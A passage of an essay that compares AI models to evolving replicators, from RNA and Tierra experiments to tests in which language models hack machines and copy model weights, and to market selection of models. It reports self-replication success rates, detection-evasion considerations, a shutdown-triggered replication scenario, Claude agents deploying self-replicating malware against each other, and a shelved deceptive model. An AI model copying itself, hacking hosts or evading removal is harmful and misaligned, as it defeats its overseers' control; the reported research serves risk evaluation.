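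Researchers in the field tend to favour demographic causes for the disappearance of Neanderthals. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) surveyed 216 respondents, who rated possible causes from 0 to 6. Small population size averaged 4.44, and modern humans' cognitive advantages averaged 2.19. But the two explanations overlap if better skills allow the land to support more people. Models of the replacement do show that replacement alone is not evidence of greater ability.

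### How long humans remained rare

No human species was yet numerous in the Neanderthals' time, despite large brains and stone tools. Geneticists estimate past population sizes from differences among the genomes of living people. These estimates refer to breeding individuals in an idealised population, so the actual number of people may have been several times higher.

In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues estimated that our ancestors went through a severe population bottleneck beginning about 930,000 years ago. The New York Times (2023) reported that the population fell from about 98,000 breeding individuals to fewer than 1,280 and stayed that small for 117,000 years. But *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that a model with this bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human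 lineage* (2010) had inferred a milder fall, from 100,000 to 10,000, about a million years ago.

Even the milder estimate implies that humans were rare for a very long time. The population grew from perhaps 5 million when farming began, about 12,000 years ago, to more than 8 billion now, an average of about 0.06% a year. At that rate, 10,000 people would become 5 million in about 10,000 years. The population must therefore have grown more slowly for most of human history, until something changed.

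Human brains did not get bigger during those 12,000 years, but people accumulated far more knowledge and cooperated in much larger groups. This is consistent with a threshold like the one in Wakano and colleagues' model, above which skills support more people and more people sustain more skills. But farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so a warmer and steadier climate probably mattered too. If there was a threshold, crossing it depended on what whole societies could do in a suitable environment, and individual intelligence had not been enough.

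This evidence all comes from one lineage, and only survivors can study it, as in Mayr and Sagan's debate. About 100,000 years ago, our species shared the world with Neanderthals, Denisovans and at least two small-bodied island species. These other humans have all disappeared, while chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, which were probably less capable, remain.

If our species eliminated the other human species, it may have been because they were so similar to us. They probably ate much of the same food and lived in many of the same places, while the great apes, which survived, lived mainly in forests. In that case, the overlap between two species' needs mattered more than the difference in their intelligence.

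### Whether more intelligent species usually eliminate others

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. The only example they know of is humans. They point out that less intelligent species have often eliminated more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, for example, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species.

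More recent cases are easier to trace. After people accidentally brought the brown tree snake to Guam in the 1940s or early 1950s, it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Although it has no nervous system, a fungus that infects amphibians' skin has contributed to the presumed extinction of about 90 species since the mid-twentieth century.

Richards and colleagues name three ways one species drives another extinct: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the climate or habitat. They argue that AI cannot currently do any of these alone, because people supply its hardware and energy and control its weapons and its effects on the climate. They expect a superintelligence to recognise this dependence and preserve people, so they think mutual benefit is more likely than competition.

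A published response accepts that intelligence does not decide most extinctions, but argues that this is because the difference in intelligence between most species is too small to matter. It suggests that humans only five times as intelligent as rhinos might never have endangered them. The actual gap is larger, and it allowed people to make weapons, track rhinos and organise hunts for their horns, without any malice towards them. The response adds that AI's dependence on people may be temporary.

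There is no scale on which people are five times as intelligent as rhinos, so we can only guess how large the gap in intelligence must be. Intelligence alone also doesn't explain when rhinos declined. Their number fell from about 500,000 at the beginning of the twentieth century to about 27,000 today, but human brains had already been roughly their present size for hundreds of thousands of years. Guns, roads and international trade caused much of the decline. Still, Richards and colleagues' examples, such as a fungus that kills frogs, don't show that a large advantage in intelligence is harmless, only that a species can cause extinctions without intelligence.

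### What happened to other species under human dominance

A new kind of organism can also flourish without eliminating the old ones. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* notes that bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved, and some came to live in animals' guts. It expresses the hope that machines, which do not need oxygen or organic food, might gather energy and materials elsewhere in the solar system and leave Earth to people.

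The same article explains why they might not. It describes two hypothetical AI-run states whose people no longer contribute much to the economy. One spends heavily on its people's comfort, and the other invests more in resources and technology. If they start at the same size and the first grows by 4% a year and the second by 5%, the second is about 2.6 times as large after a century and might take over the first. Bacteria survived partly because animals had little use for many of the places where bacteria lived. AI systems might have uses for land and energy that people need, even if they have no use for oxygen.

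How other species fare under human dominance depends less on their intelligence than on what people want from them and how well they cope with human activity. Chickens and cattle are numerous because people breed them. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, but farmers typically kill those raised for meat at about six weeks old.

Brown rats have spread to every continent except Antarctica, although hardly anyone wants them. They live on people's food and waste, and they breed faster than people can kill them. Large wild mammals need much more space and reproduce slowly, so many have declined. Some have recovered when people chose to protect them. Southern white rhinos rose from fewer than 100 around 1900 to more than 15,000 today, but the closely related northern white rhino is down to two females.

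People are currently like livestock in that AI systems depend on their work, much as farmers depend on their animals. If that dependence ended, people would be more like rhinos than rats, because they need land and reproduce slowly. A rat population that doubles every two months can recover from losing 90% of its members in about seven months, while a human population growing by 2% a year would need about 116 years.

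## Experiments with programs and molecules that copy themselves

Rats and rhinos differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which traits determined how well each fared among people. This question is easier to study in self-copying molecules and programs, because researchers can choose which traits the environment favors, repeat the experiment many times from the same starting point, and count the descendants.

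### Viral RNA in a test tube

Donald Mills, Roy Peterson and Sol Spiegelman published the classic experiment in 1967. They put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of RNA's building blocks. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, gradually cutting the interval to 5 minutes. The virus normally needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the copying enzyme, but the RNA in the tube needed neither. Its success depended only on how many copies a molecule left before the next transfer.

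By the end, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that it had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence the enzyme recognises. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the RNA had to keep that sequence. Without it, even the shortest RNA would have left no copies.

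The review *Protein engineering* reports that the shortened RNA multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor. If copying time were proportional to length, losing 83% of its length would make copying only about six times as fast. The remaining factor of about 2.5 must have come from other changes, such as a better fit with the enzyme.

Reviews disagree about how much the RNA shrank, probably because Spiegelman's laboratory bred several short forms. *Viruses and Evolution* reports a drop from 4,217 to 218 nucleotides (the units of RNA), while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* reports one from 3,300 to 470.

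In the tube, the short RNA was much fitter than the virus it came from, but alone in a bacterium it would have left no descendants, because it no longer carried the instructions for the enzyme. Selection could also add abilities when conditions in the tube favored them. Spiegelman's group repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, which hinders RNA copying, and after 25 rounds the RNA had three new mutations and resisted the chemical better.

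### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra in 1990 to see whether programs could evolve in a computer without a person choosing which ones survived. The programs each occupied part of the memory, took turns running on the processor and copied themselves with occasional errors. When the memory filled up, the system deleted old and faulty programs. Ray described the results in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991).

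The first program was 80 instructions long. Soon, programs of 45 instructions appeared that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites could not reproduce alone, so their numbers fell whenever hosts became scarce. Some hosts evolved resistance, and others evolved a way to take over a parasite's processor time and use it to copy themselves.

Programs that did not depend on others also shrank. One had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for the original. But short programs had this advantage when Ray gave every program the same processor time, and he could remove or reverse it by giving longer programs more. More intricate code could also spread if it was faster. One lineage evolved a copying routine that moved three instructions per cycle instead of one.

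In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a computer's memory with short random programs instead of starting with one that could copy itself. The programs ran in pairs and could overwrite each other. In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs arose and took over, although the experiment didn't reward programs for any behavior.

### Functions that evolved in Avida

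Avida, developed a few years after Tierra, also contains programs that copy themselves with errors, but Avida's programs can get extra processor time by doing logical tasks. Richard Lenski, who began the long experiment with *E. coli*, used Avida with Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). They started 50 populations from a program that could only copy itself. The simplest tasks doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called "equals", multiplied it by 32. To do "equals", a program must compare two binary numbers digit by digit and mark where they match.

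"Equals" evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In another 50, the researchers rewarded "equals" but none of the eight simpler tasks, and it never evolved. A large reward for "equals" was therefore not enough, because programs had to build it from simpler abilities that also brought them processor time. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, 18 of the 111 mutations that led to "equals" were harmful when they arose.

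A simple calculation shows why the reward matters so much. Suppose a 50-instruction program needs 20 more instructions to do a task, so that copying takes 40% more steps. The new ability spreads if it increases processor time by more than 40%. In the time that the original program takes to double ten times, the numbers would be:

| Program | Copies descended from one |
|---|---|
| Original, 50 instructions | 1,024 |
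| 70 instructions, task brings no reward | about 140 |
| 70 instructions, task doubles processor speed | about 20,000 |

Programs can also lose abilities. In *Ecological Specialization and Adaptive Decay in Digital Organisms* (2007), Elizabeth Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski moved versatile Avida programs into an environment that rewarded only one task. Many lost the ability to perform tasks that no longer brought a reward. Selection can remove an ability that slows copying, but an ability that doesn't slow copying can also decay, because mutations damage it and selection doesn't remove the damaged programs.

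In these experiments, selection builds capability when getting resources depends on it, and removes capability that only slows copying. The results show no general tendency towards simplicity or intelligence.

### When the slower copier wins

An experiment in Avida directly tests Harris's formula for survival of the flattest, in which a lineage that tolerates mutations overtakes a fitter but more fragile one. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang and colleagues (2001) started with 40 different programs. From each program they evolved two populations in the same environment, one with four times the mutation rate of the other.

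In 12 of the 40 pairs, the low-mutation population produced a program that copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made these pairs compete at various mutation rates. In all 12, the slower program won once the rate was high enough, because changes to its code did less damage.

In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007), Rafael Sanjuán and colleagues found the same effect in vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. They compared two populations of the virus, one of which grew faster under normal conditions. When they added chemicals that cause mutations, the slower population outcompeted the faster one because it tolerated mutations better.

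The results are a reason not to predict a winner from how well a perfect copy performs, although copying speed is not the same as capability.

### Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves

Tierra's programs could copy themselves but do little else, whereas language models could write essays and software before they could set up a working copy of themselves.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, giving each ten attempts to set up a copy of itself on a second machine. Eleven succeeded at least once. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion each succeeded seven times. The smallest successful model had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The paper gives this model's success rate as 10% in the introduction and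 30% in the results.

More capable models tended to succeed more often. The correlation between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a collection of general tests, was 0.69, so the scores account for about half of the variation in success rates. No system with a score below 39 succeeded. This may reflect a threshold, since a single mistake among many steps can ruin an attempt, but ten attempts per system are too few to rule out occasional success. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten.

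In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 separate tasks related to replication. The models succeeded at many of the component tasks, but this does not guarantee that they could complete the whole process, and the researchers concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

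*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, run at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. The systems had to break into the second machine before they could set up a copy there. In the table, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
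|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Opus 4.6 was released only nine months after Opus 4, and both companies have released stronger models since. The last column shows that copying depends on willingness as well as ability. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B were equally successful when they tried, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so the smaller model produced copies in nearly twice the share of its runs. Refusing would lower the fitness of a lineage that had to copy itself, even though it does not make a model less capable.

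Copies could also make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in turn, across three continents, in 2 hours 41 minutes. In separate tests on different targets, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

For a population to grow, each copy must make more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. That would take at least 17 attempts at a success rate of 6%, but only two at 81%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a Palisade simulation in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes, and would reach about 170 million after another twelve hours at that pace. The simulation assumes that there is an unlimited supply of machines to break into and that every copy is as good at copying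 as Opus. In the tests, however, the copies Opus made were Qwen models, which succeed much less often.

### The ability to copy and the ease of being copied

Opus 4.6 was the best copier in Palisade's test, but it made no copies of itself. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, so Claude and GPT had to copy Qwen's weights instead. Similarly, the enzyme in Spiegelman's tube copied the RNA but not itself. When one lineage copies another in this way, greater capability in the first raises the fitness of the second.

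How good a system is at making copies is therefore separate from how easily it can spread to a new machine, whether it does the copying itself or someone else does. More capable models appear to be better at making copies, but they also tend to be larger, and greater size and hardware needs make it harder for a model to spread.

Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, but 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Running it requires two powerful data-centre chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so an operator could run about four copies of it for the same money.

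The smaller model also succeeded more often in Palisade's test. It belonged to a newer generation, and developers keep finding ways to make models of a given size more capable. Similarly, two models in Pan and colleagues' tests both had 70% results, although one was almost four times as large as the other. The trade-off between capability and size therefore applies best to models of the same generation. Over time, models can become both better at copying themselves and easier to copy.

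A simple computer worm, a program that spreads between machines without human help, can copy itself far faster than any language model. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached about 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Slammer was 376 bytes long, and Qwen3.5-122B is about 300 million times as large. But Slammer depended on one flaw in one kind of software, and owners could stop it by installing an update. Scientific American describes a laboratory worm that ran on a freely available AI model in an isolated environment and did not depend on any single weakness. Capability could therefore help a lineage last in a changing environment even while making each copy slower to produce.

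*Personality self-replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes copying a model's weights from copying only an agent's personality, meaning the instructions and memories that give the agent its character. If these take up a megabyte, they are about 119,000 times smaller than Qwen3.5-122B's weights. Such an agent is easy to copy, but like a Tierra parasite it needs a host, and a company that hosts the model can cut it off.

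### Small models on household devices

Many homes have televisions and other devices with some computing power and weak security. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman warned on behalf of Anthropic that small models might be months away from spreading across such devices (*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). The models would be hard to stop because there would be no central point to switch off, although their numbers might take days to double.

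Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger model GLM-5.2, and models stronger than it, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from the tests.

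In *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), the security firm Red Code reports that a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of device. The model it installed was different from itself, so the experiment tested the ability to copy but not a complete life cycle. The success rate rose from about 45% to 84% as agents kept information from earlier attempts, while advice from the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference, so local knowledge helped more than general ability in this test.

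Larger models can run on such devices if several devices share the work. *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which one model ran across 15 television boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. A single copy occupies 15 devices that might otherwise hold several smaller models, and it may stop working if a few of them go offline.

Red Code gives Anthropic's estimates that preparing devices would take 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for a 26-billion-parameter model. If every copy made one more copy in that time and none failed, the number of copies would grow 10-fold to 64-fold in a week for the smaller model and 2-fold to 5-fold for the larger one.

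The larger model could make up for some of this by failing less often. Suppose an attempt takes the small model 40 hours and the larger one 110. Even if the larger model always succeeded, the small one would multiply as fast if about 29% of its attempts succeeded. If owners cleared every infected device after 100 hours, the larger model would never finish its first copy, while the small one would have time for two attempts.

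If such models could change as they spread, they might evolve as Spiegelman's RNA did, with selection favouring smaller versions until they began to lose something they needed for copying. The RNA needed the sequence that the enzyme recognised, while an AI model would need to cope with unfamiliar devices and with people trying to remove it, which might require a good deal of general capability.

### How far the tests resemble the world outside

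In all these tests the researchers made copying easier than it would normally be. Pan and colleagues gave the systems access to the second machine. Air and colleagues required the systems to break in, but told them which machine to attack, planted one simple weakness in it and left out the usual defences. The target also needed suitable chips, which few machines on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such chips would probably be the main bottleneck.

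In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, specialists stressed how large the models are. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption, called the system "more a worm with a planner attached". Moving more than a hundred gigabytes through a monitored network would probably produce suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much hardware to replicate itself. Both were more worried about criminals using AI to speed up ordinary attacks.

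Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models, so they might not stand out. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, whereas a 2024 security report found that organisations typically took ten days to discover an intrusion. This reply is more convincing for a badly monitored AI company than for a hospital or a school, where such a large, sudden transfer would be unusual.

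The success rates are therefore probably higher than the same models would achieve against well-defended machines. They may be lower than a determined attacker could achieve with the models, because nobody had trained them for the task. The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves, although the Claude, GPT and Qwen models did not all use the same supporting software.

The tests also provide little evidence about whether AI systems would copy themselves without instructions. Pan and colleagues observed some cases, but only in a scenario they had designed so that the system would discover a plan to shut it down. AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025.

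### Populations of language-model agents

Besides copying, an evolution experiment like Avida's needs inherited differences and competition over many generations. A few recent studies of language models have some of these elements.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a simulated world where they used up energy and died when it ran out. Agents could gather food, share it, attack one another or reproduce. When food was plentiful, they reproduced and shared it without being instructed to. Attack rates exceeded 80% in the strongest models when food was extremely scarce. The study mainly examined how agents behaved, so we can't conclude from it whether stronger models would have displaced weaker ones.

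Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added selection in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents could give resources to one another, and each gift was worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. After each generation, the six richest agents stayed, and six new ones devised their strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and much richer, while populations of GPT-4o did not. Each population contained only one model. In a mixed population, GPT-4o agents might have grown richer than the Claude agents by accepting their gifts and giving little back. Claude could then have become less common, even though it was better for the group.

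*Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, is closer to Tierra. A language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a computer's memory, and each new program had to beat the earlier ones. The programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had not faced before. As in Avida, a general ability grew because success depended on it. But here the researchers set the rules for which programs survived, and the model that wrote the programs did not change.

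Competition can also arise without anyone intending it to drive evolution. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic gave three instances of one Claude model incompatible tasks on the same software, and that the instances attacked each other with self-replicating malware. The malware multiplied, but the number of agents stayed at three.

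A fuller test of whether capability raises fitness would let models of different ability and size copy themselves on a shared, limited set of chips, then count the copies of each. The result would depend on how copies got their chips. If every copy received the same number, large models might not be able to run. If copies earned chips by doing useful work, a large model could spread by earning more than it used. Researchers would have to run the experiment under both rules, as Lenski and colleagues did when they ran Avida with and without rewards for the simpler tasks.

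## Which AI systems people keep, copy and retire

Developers and their customers decide every day which models get chips to run on. Records of those decisions can show whether people favour more capable models, but not how the models would fare if they had to get chips themselves.

Which AI systems people copy most depends on what counts as a copy. A closed model may exist as a few sets of weights on its developer's servers, each handling many conversations at once. Anyone can download an open model, but a downloaded file may never run. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) cites QwQ-32B, which a fair number of hosting companies offered but few customers used. Most usage data therefore count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Token counts measure activity better than file counts do, but they understate how much hardware large models occupy, because large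 models need more computing power per token.

The most detailed public counts come from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. It handled just under 1% of the market in 2025, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its customers can change models by editing one line of code, so they probably switch more readily than most.

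### Capability and popularity

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models score higher for succeeding at harder benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Four of the ten models in OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* for early September 2026 had scores in the index. The table compares them with the four highest-scoring models that Epoch AI had listed by then.

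| Model | Index score | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 12.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) | 143.1 | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M3 (free) | 147.8 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | below the top ten |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | below the top ten |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | below the top ten |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | below the top ten |

None of the most capable models was among the most used, but the popular ones were not weak. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, released in July 2026, scored as high as the best model of five months earlier. The ranking does not account for price, and customers may send large amounts of simple work to cheap models while saving the best ones for hard problems.

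*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. With price, speed and developer held fixed, a model that was one standard deviation more capable had about 15 times the share of tokens. One standard deviation is roughly the capability that the models in use gained in a year. Doubling the price was associated with a 38% smaller share, and doubling the speed with a 13% larger one. Using the Epoch index instead of the paper's own measure of capability changed the estimate for capability by no more than 11%.

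Taken literally, these numbers mean that a model one standard deviation better than its rival could cost about 50 times as much and keep the same share, which is hard to believe. Expensive models often have advantages that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, and this would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. If the true price effect were about three times as strong, the better model could cost only four times as much.

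*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, while Zhang and colleagues' estimate implies about 7.5% more. The study's raw comparison misses most of the effect of price because cheap models also tend to be worse. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost almost 40 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B Instruct but had roughly 9,000 times the usage.

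How much capability matters also depends on the work. Zhang and colleagues estimated its effect separately for twelve uses, and then predicted how quickly a model should lose its share of each:

weekly decline = *θ*(1 − *s*)*g*

Here *θ* is how strongly customers respond to capability, *s* is the model's share, and *g* is how much the capability of the models in use grows per week. A model can therefore lose share just because its rivals improve.

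| Use | Effect of one standard deviation on share | Predicted time to lose half | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 21 times | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Role-play | 9 times | 18 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Legal work | 4.5 times | 26 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 6 times | 22 weeks | no decline |
| Trivia | 1.7 times | 63 weeks | 37 weeks |

The formula is roughly right on average, although it fails for translation. The contrast between programming and trivia fits the earlier argument that capability should matter most where people can check the results. But the table uses data that end in May 2025, and adding later data lowers the figure for programming to about 7 times and nearly eliminates the effect for trivia. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the later data list only the 50 largest models in each category, but part seems real and coincides with customers concentrating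 on a few leading models that differ little in capability.

### Other reasons why a model spreads

Customers do not always choose the better model, even when it is cheaper. In 2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at roughly six times the price of open models, though open models typically caught up with the best closed ones within months. Nagle and Yue found many cases in which customers paid more for a closed model that scored lower than an open alternative. Moving all of that use to the better open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or distrust of foreign models may explain these choices, but their data cannot separate these causes.

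Timing may also affect which models people keep. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still active with it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think that the first model able to do a job keeps the customers who build their software around it. The early users may also have been more committed from the beginning, since people chose when to start.

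Such loyalty evidently has limits, since only two of the top ten models by tokens in the month to late October 2026 came from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to OpenRouter. Most of the others were inexpensive models from Chinese developers. The choice of measure matters here too, because a developer with few tokens can still earn a lot. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models accounted for about 20% of the tokens but less than 5% of the revenue.

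Distribution and law can change how a model is used even when the model stays the same. When some consumer apps offered an xAI model for free in late 2025, its traffic shifted from almost all programming towards role-play and other uses. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, which limited the spread of its chatbot there regardless of how well it performed.

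These influences can make capability look more or less important than it is. A famous developer may sell a capable model partly on its name, while a free model may spread despite being mediocre. Offering randomly chosen customers different models at the same price would show the effect of capability more clearly than any of these records.

### Short-lived versions and long-lived lineages

The most capable models lose revenue share quickly. Zhang and colleagues studied versions that ranked in the top tenth for capability at release. The typical version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4% of that share after a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of what it lost. Developers announced a version's retirement after a median of 11 months and stopped serving it after 16. By the announcement, its share had fallen to a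 fortieth of its peak, so customers had caused most of the decline before developers retired it.

An AI model's relative fitness, measured by its share of tokens, can fall sharply while its absolute fitness, measured by revenue, hardly changes. Among top versions still on sale after a year, the median share of tokens had dropped by 91%, but median revenue was only 8% lower because total spending on the platform had grown about twelvefold. If the market stopped growing, the same loss of share would leave an old model with very little revenue.

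Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of Anthropic releasing its successor. The Claude lineage continued after that version declined. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single version keeps about 4% of its value after a year, while the know-how a developer carries into its next versions keeps 50% to 60%.

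### Family trees on Hugging Face

OpenRouter's records show who uses a model but not which new models people make from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers this with data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers can adapt a model by fine-tuning it (training it further), compressing it, attaching a small add-on called an adapter, or merging it with another model. They can then label the new model with its parent's name. The paper uses these labels to build family trees.

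One tree of 147 models began with a model from IBM's Granite series. That model had 18 direct offspring, but only two of them had offspring of their own, and the tree reached five generations. Some other lines of descent were nearly 40 generations deep.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance between models by comparing the text that describes each one, including its licence, languages and task. They call this text the model's DNA, although, unlike the weights, it does not determine how the model behaves. Models from the same family had more similar descriptions than random pairs. But the descriptions of two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent's, a pattern that random mutation would not produce.

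Suppose a parent model has ten traits and each of its offspring differs from it in one, chosen at random. Each offspring shares nine traits with the parent, but two siblings usually share only eight with each other. If both have the same change, such as a new licence, they share all ten. The pattern on Hugging Face therefore suggests that developers tend to change the same traits in the same direction.

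About 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one, and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. Descendants of multilingual models tended to list only English. Descriptions became about half as long from one generation to the next, and roughly 30% of the derived models' descriptions contained a phrase indicating that software had written them. Tasks changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of the typical changes between tasks fitted a single ordering of the tasks.

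Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressures from the market and developers' habits. But a consistent difference between parents and offspring belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes made during copying. Selection would appear in the first term, for example if models with permissive licences had more offspring than those with restrictive ones. Permissive licences could spread through changes during copying even if every model had the same number of offspring. Some changes may not be deliberate, since a fine-tuning tool that automatically fills in the model description would give many siblings the same wording.

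The trees also omit relationships that developers did not record, and they show different sizes of the same Qwen model as unrelated. But they include kinds of success that rankings of language models leave out. The model with the most offspring was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images. The most downloaded was a program that detects sexually explicit images, a narrow task with steady demand. Download counts do not measure the number of users, though, because one company's software can add thousands of downloads by fetching a model each time it starts.

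### A delayed model, a shelved one and a restored one

Developers decide whether customers can choose a model, and greater capability can slow a model's spread, as it briefly did for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the coming model had "critical" cyberattack abilities, and it expanded its safety tests, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The company concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold and released it on 3 September with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

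Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. If it was at least as capable as its predecessor, as the numbering suggests, its behaviour mattered more than its capability in OpenAI's decision.

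The decision is a real example of the selection against deception that Boudry and Friederich expect from developers, who act like breeders removing a dangerous dog. It doesn't show how often deceptive models pass the tests. Although the decision ended one model's prospects, its lineage continued. Two related models, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, were in use on OpenRouter by late October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

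OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced the far more capable GPT-5, but restored the older model for paying subscribers after users protested. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for pleasing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth and conversational style.

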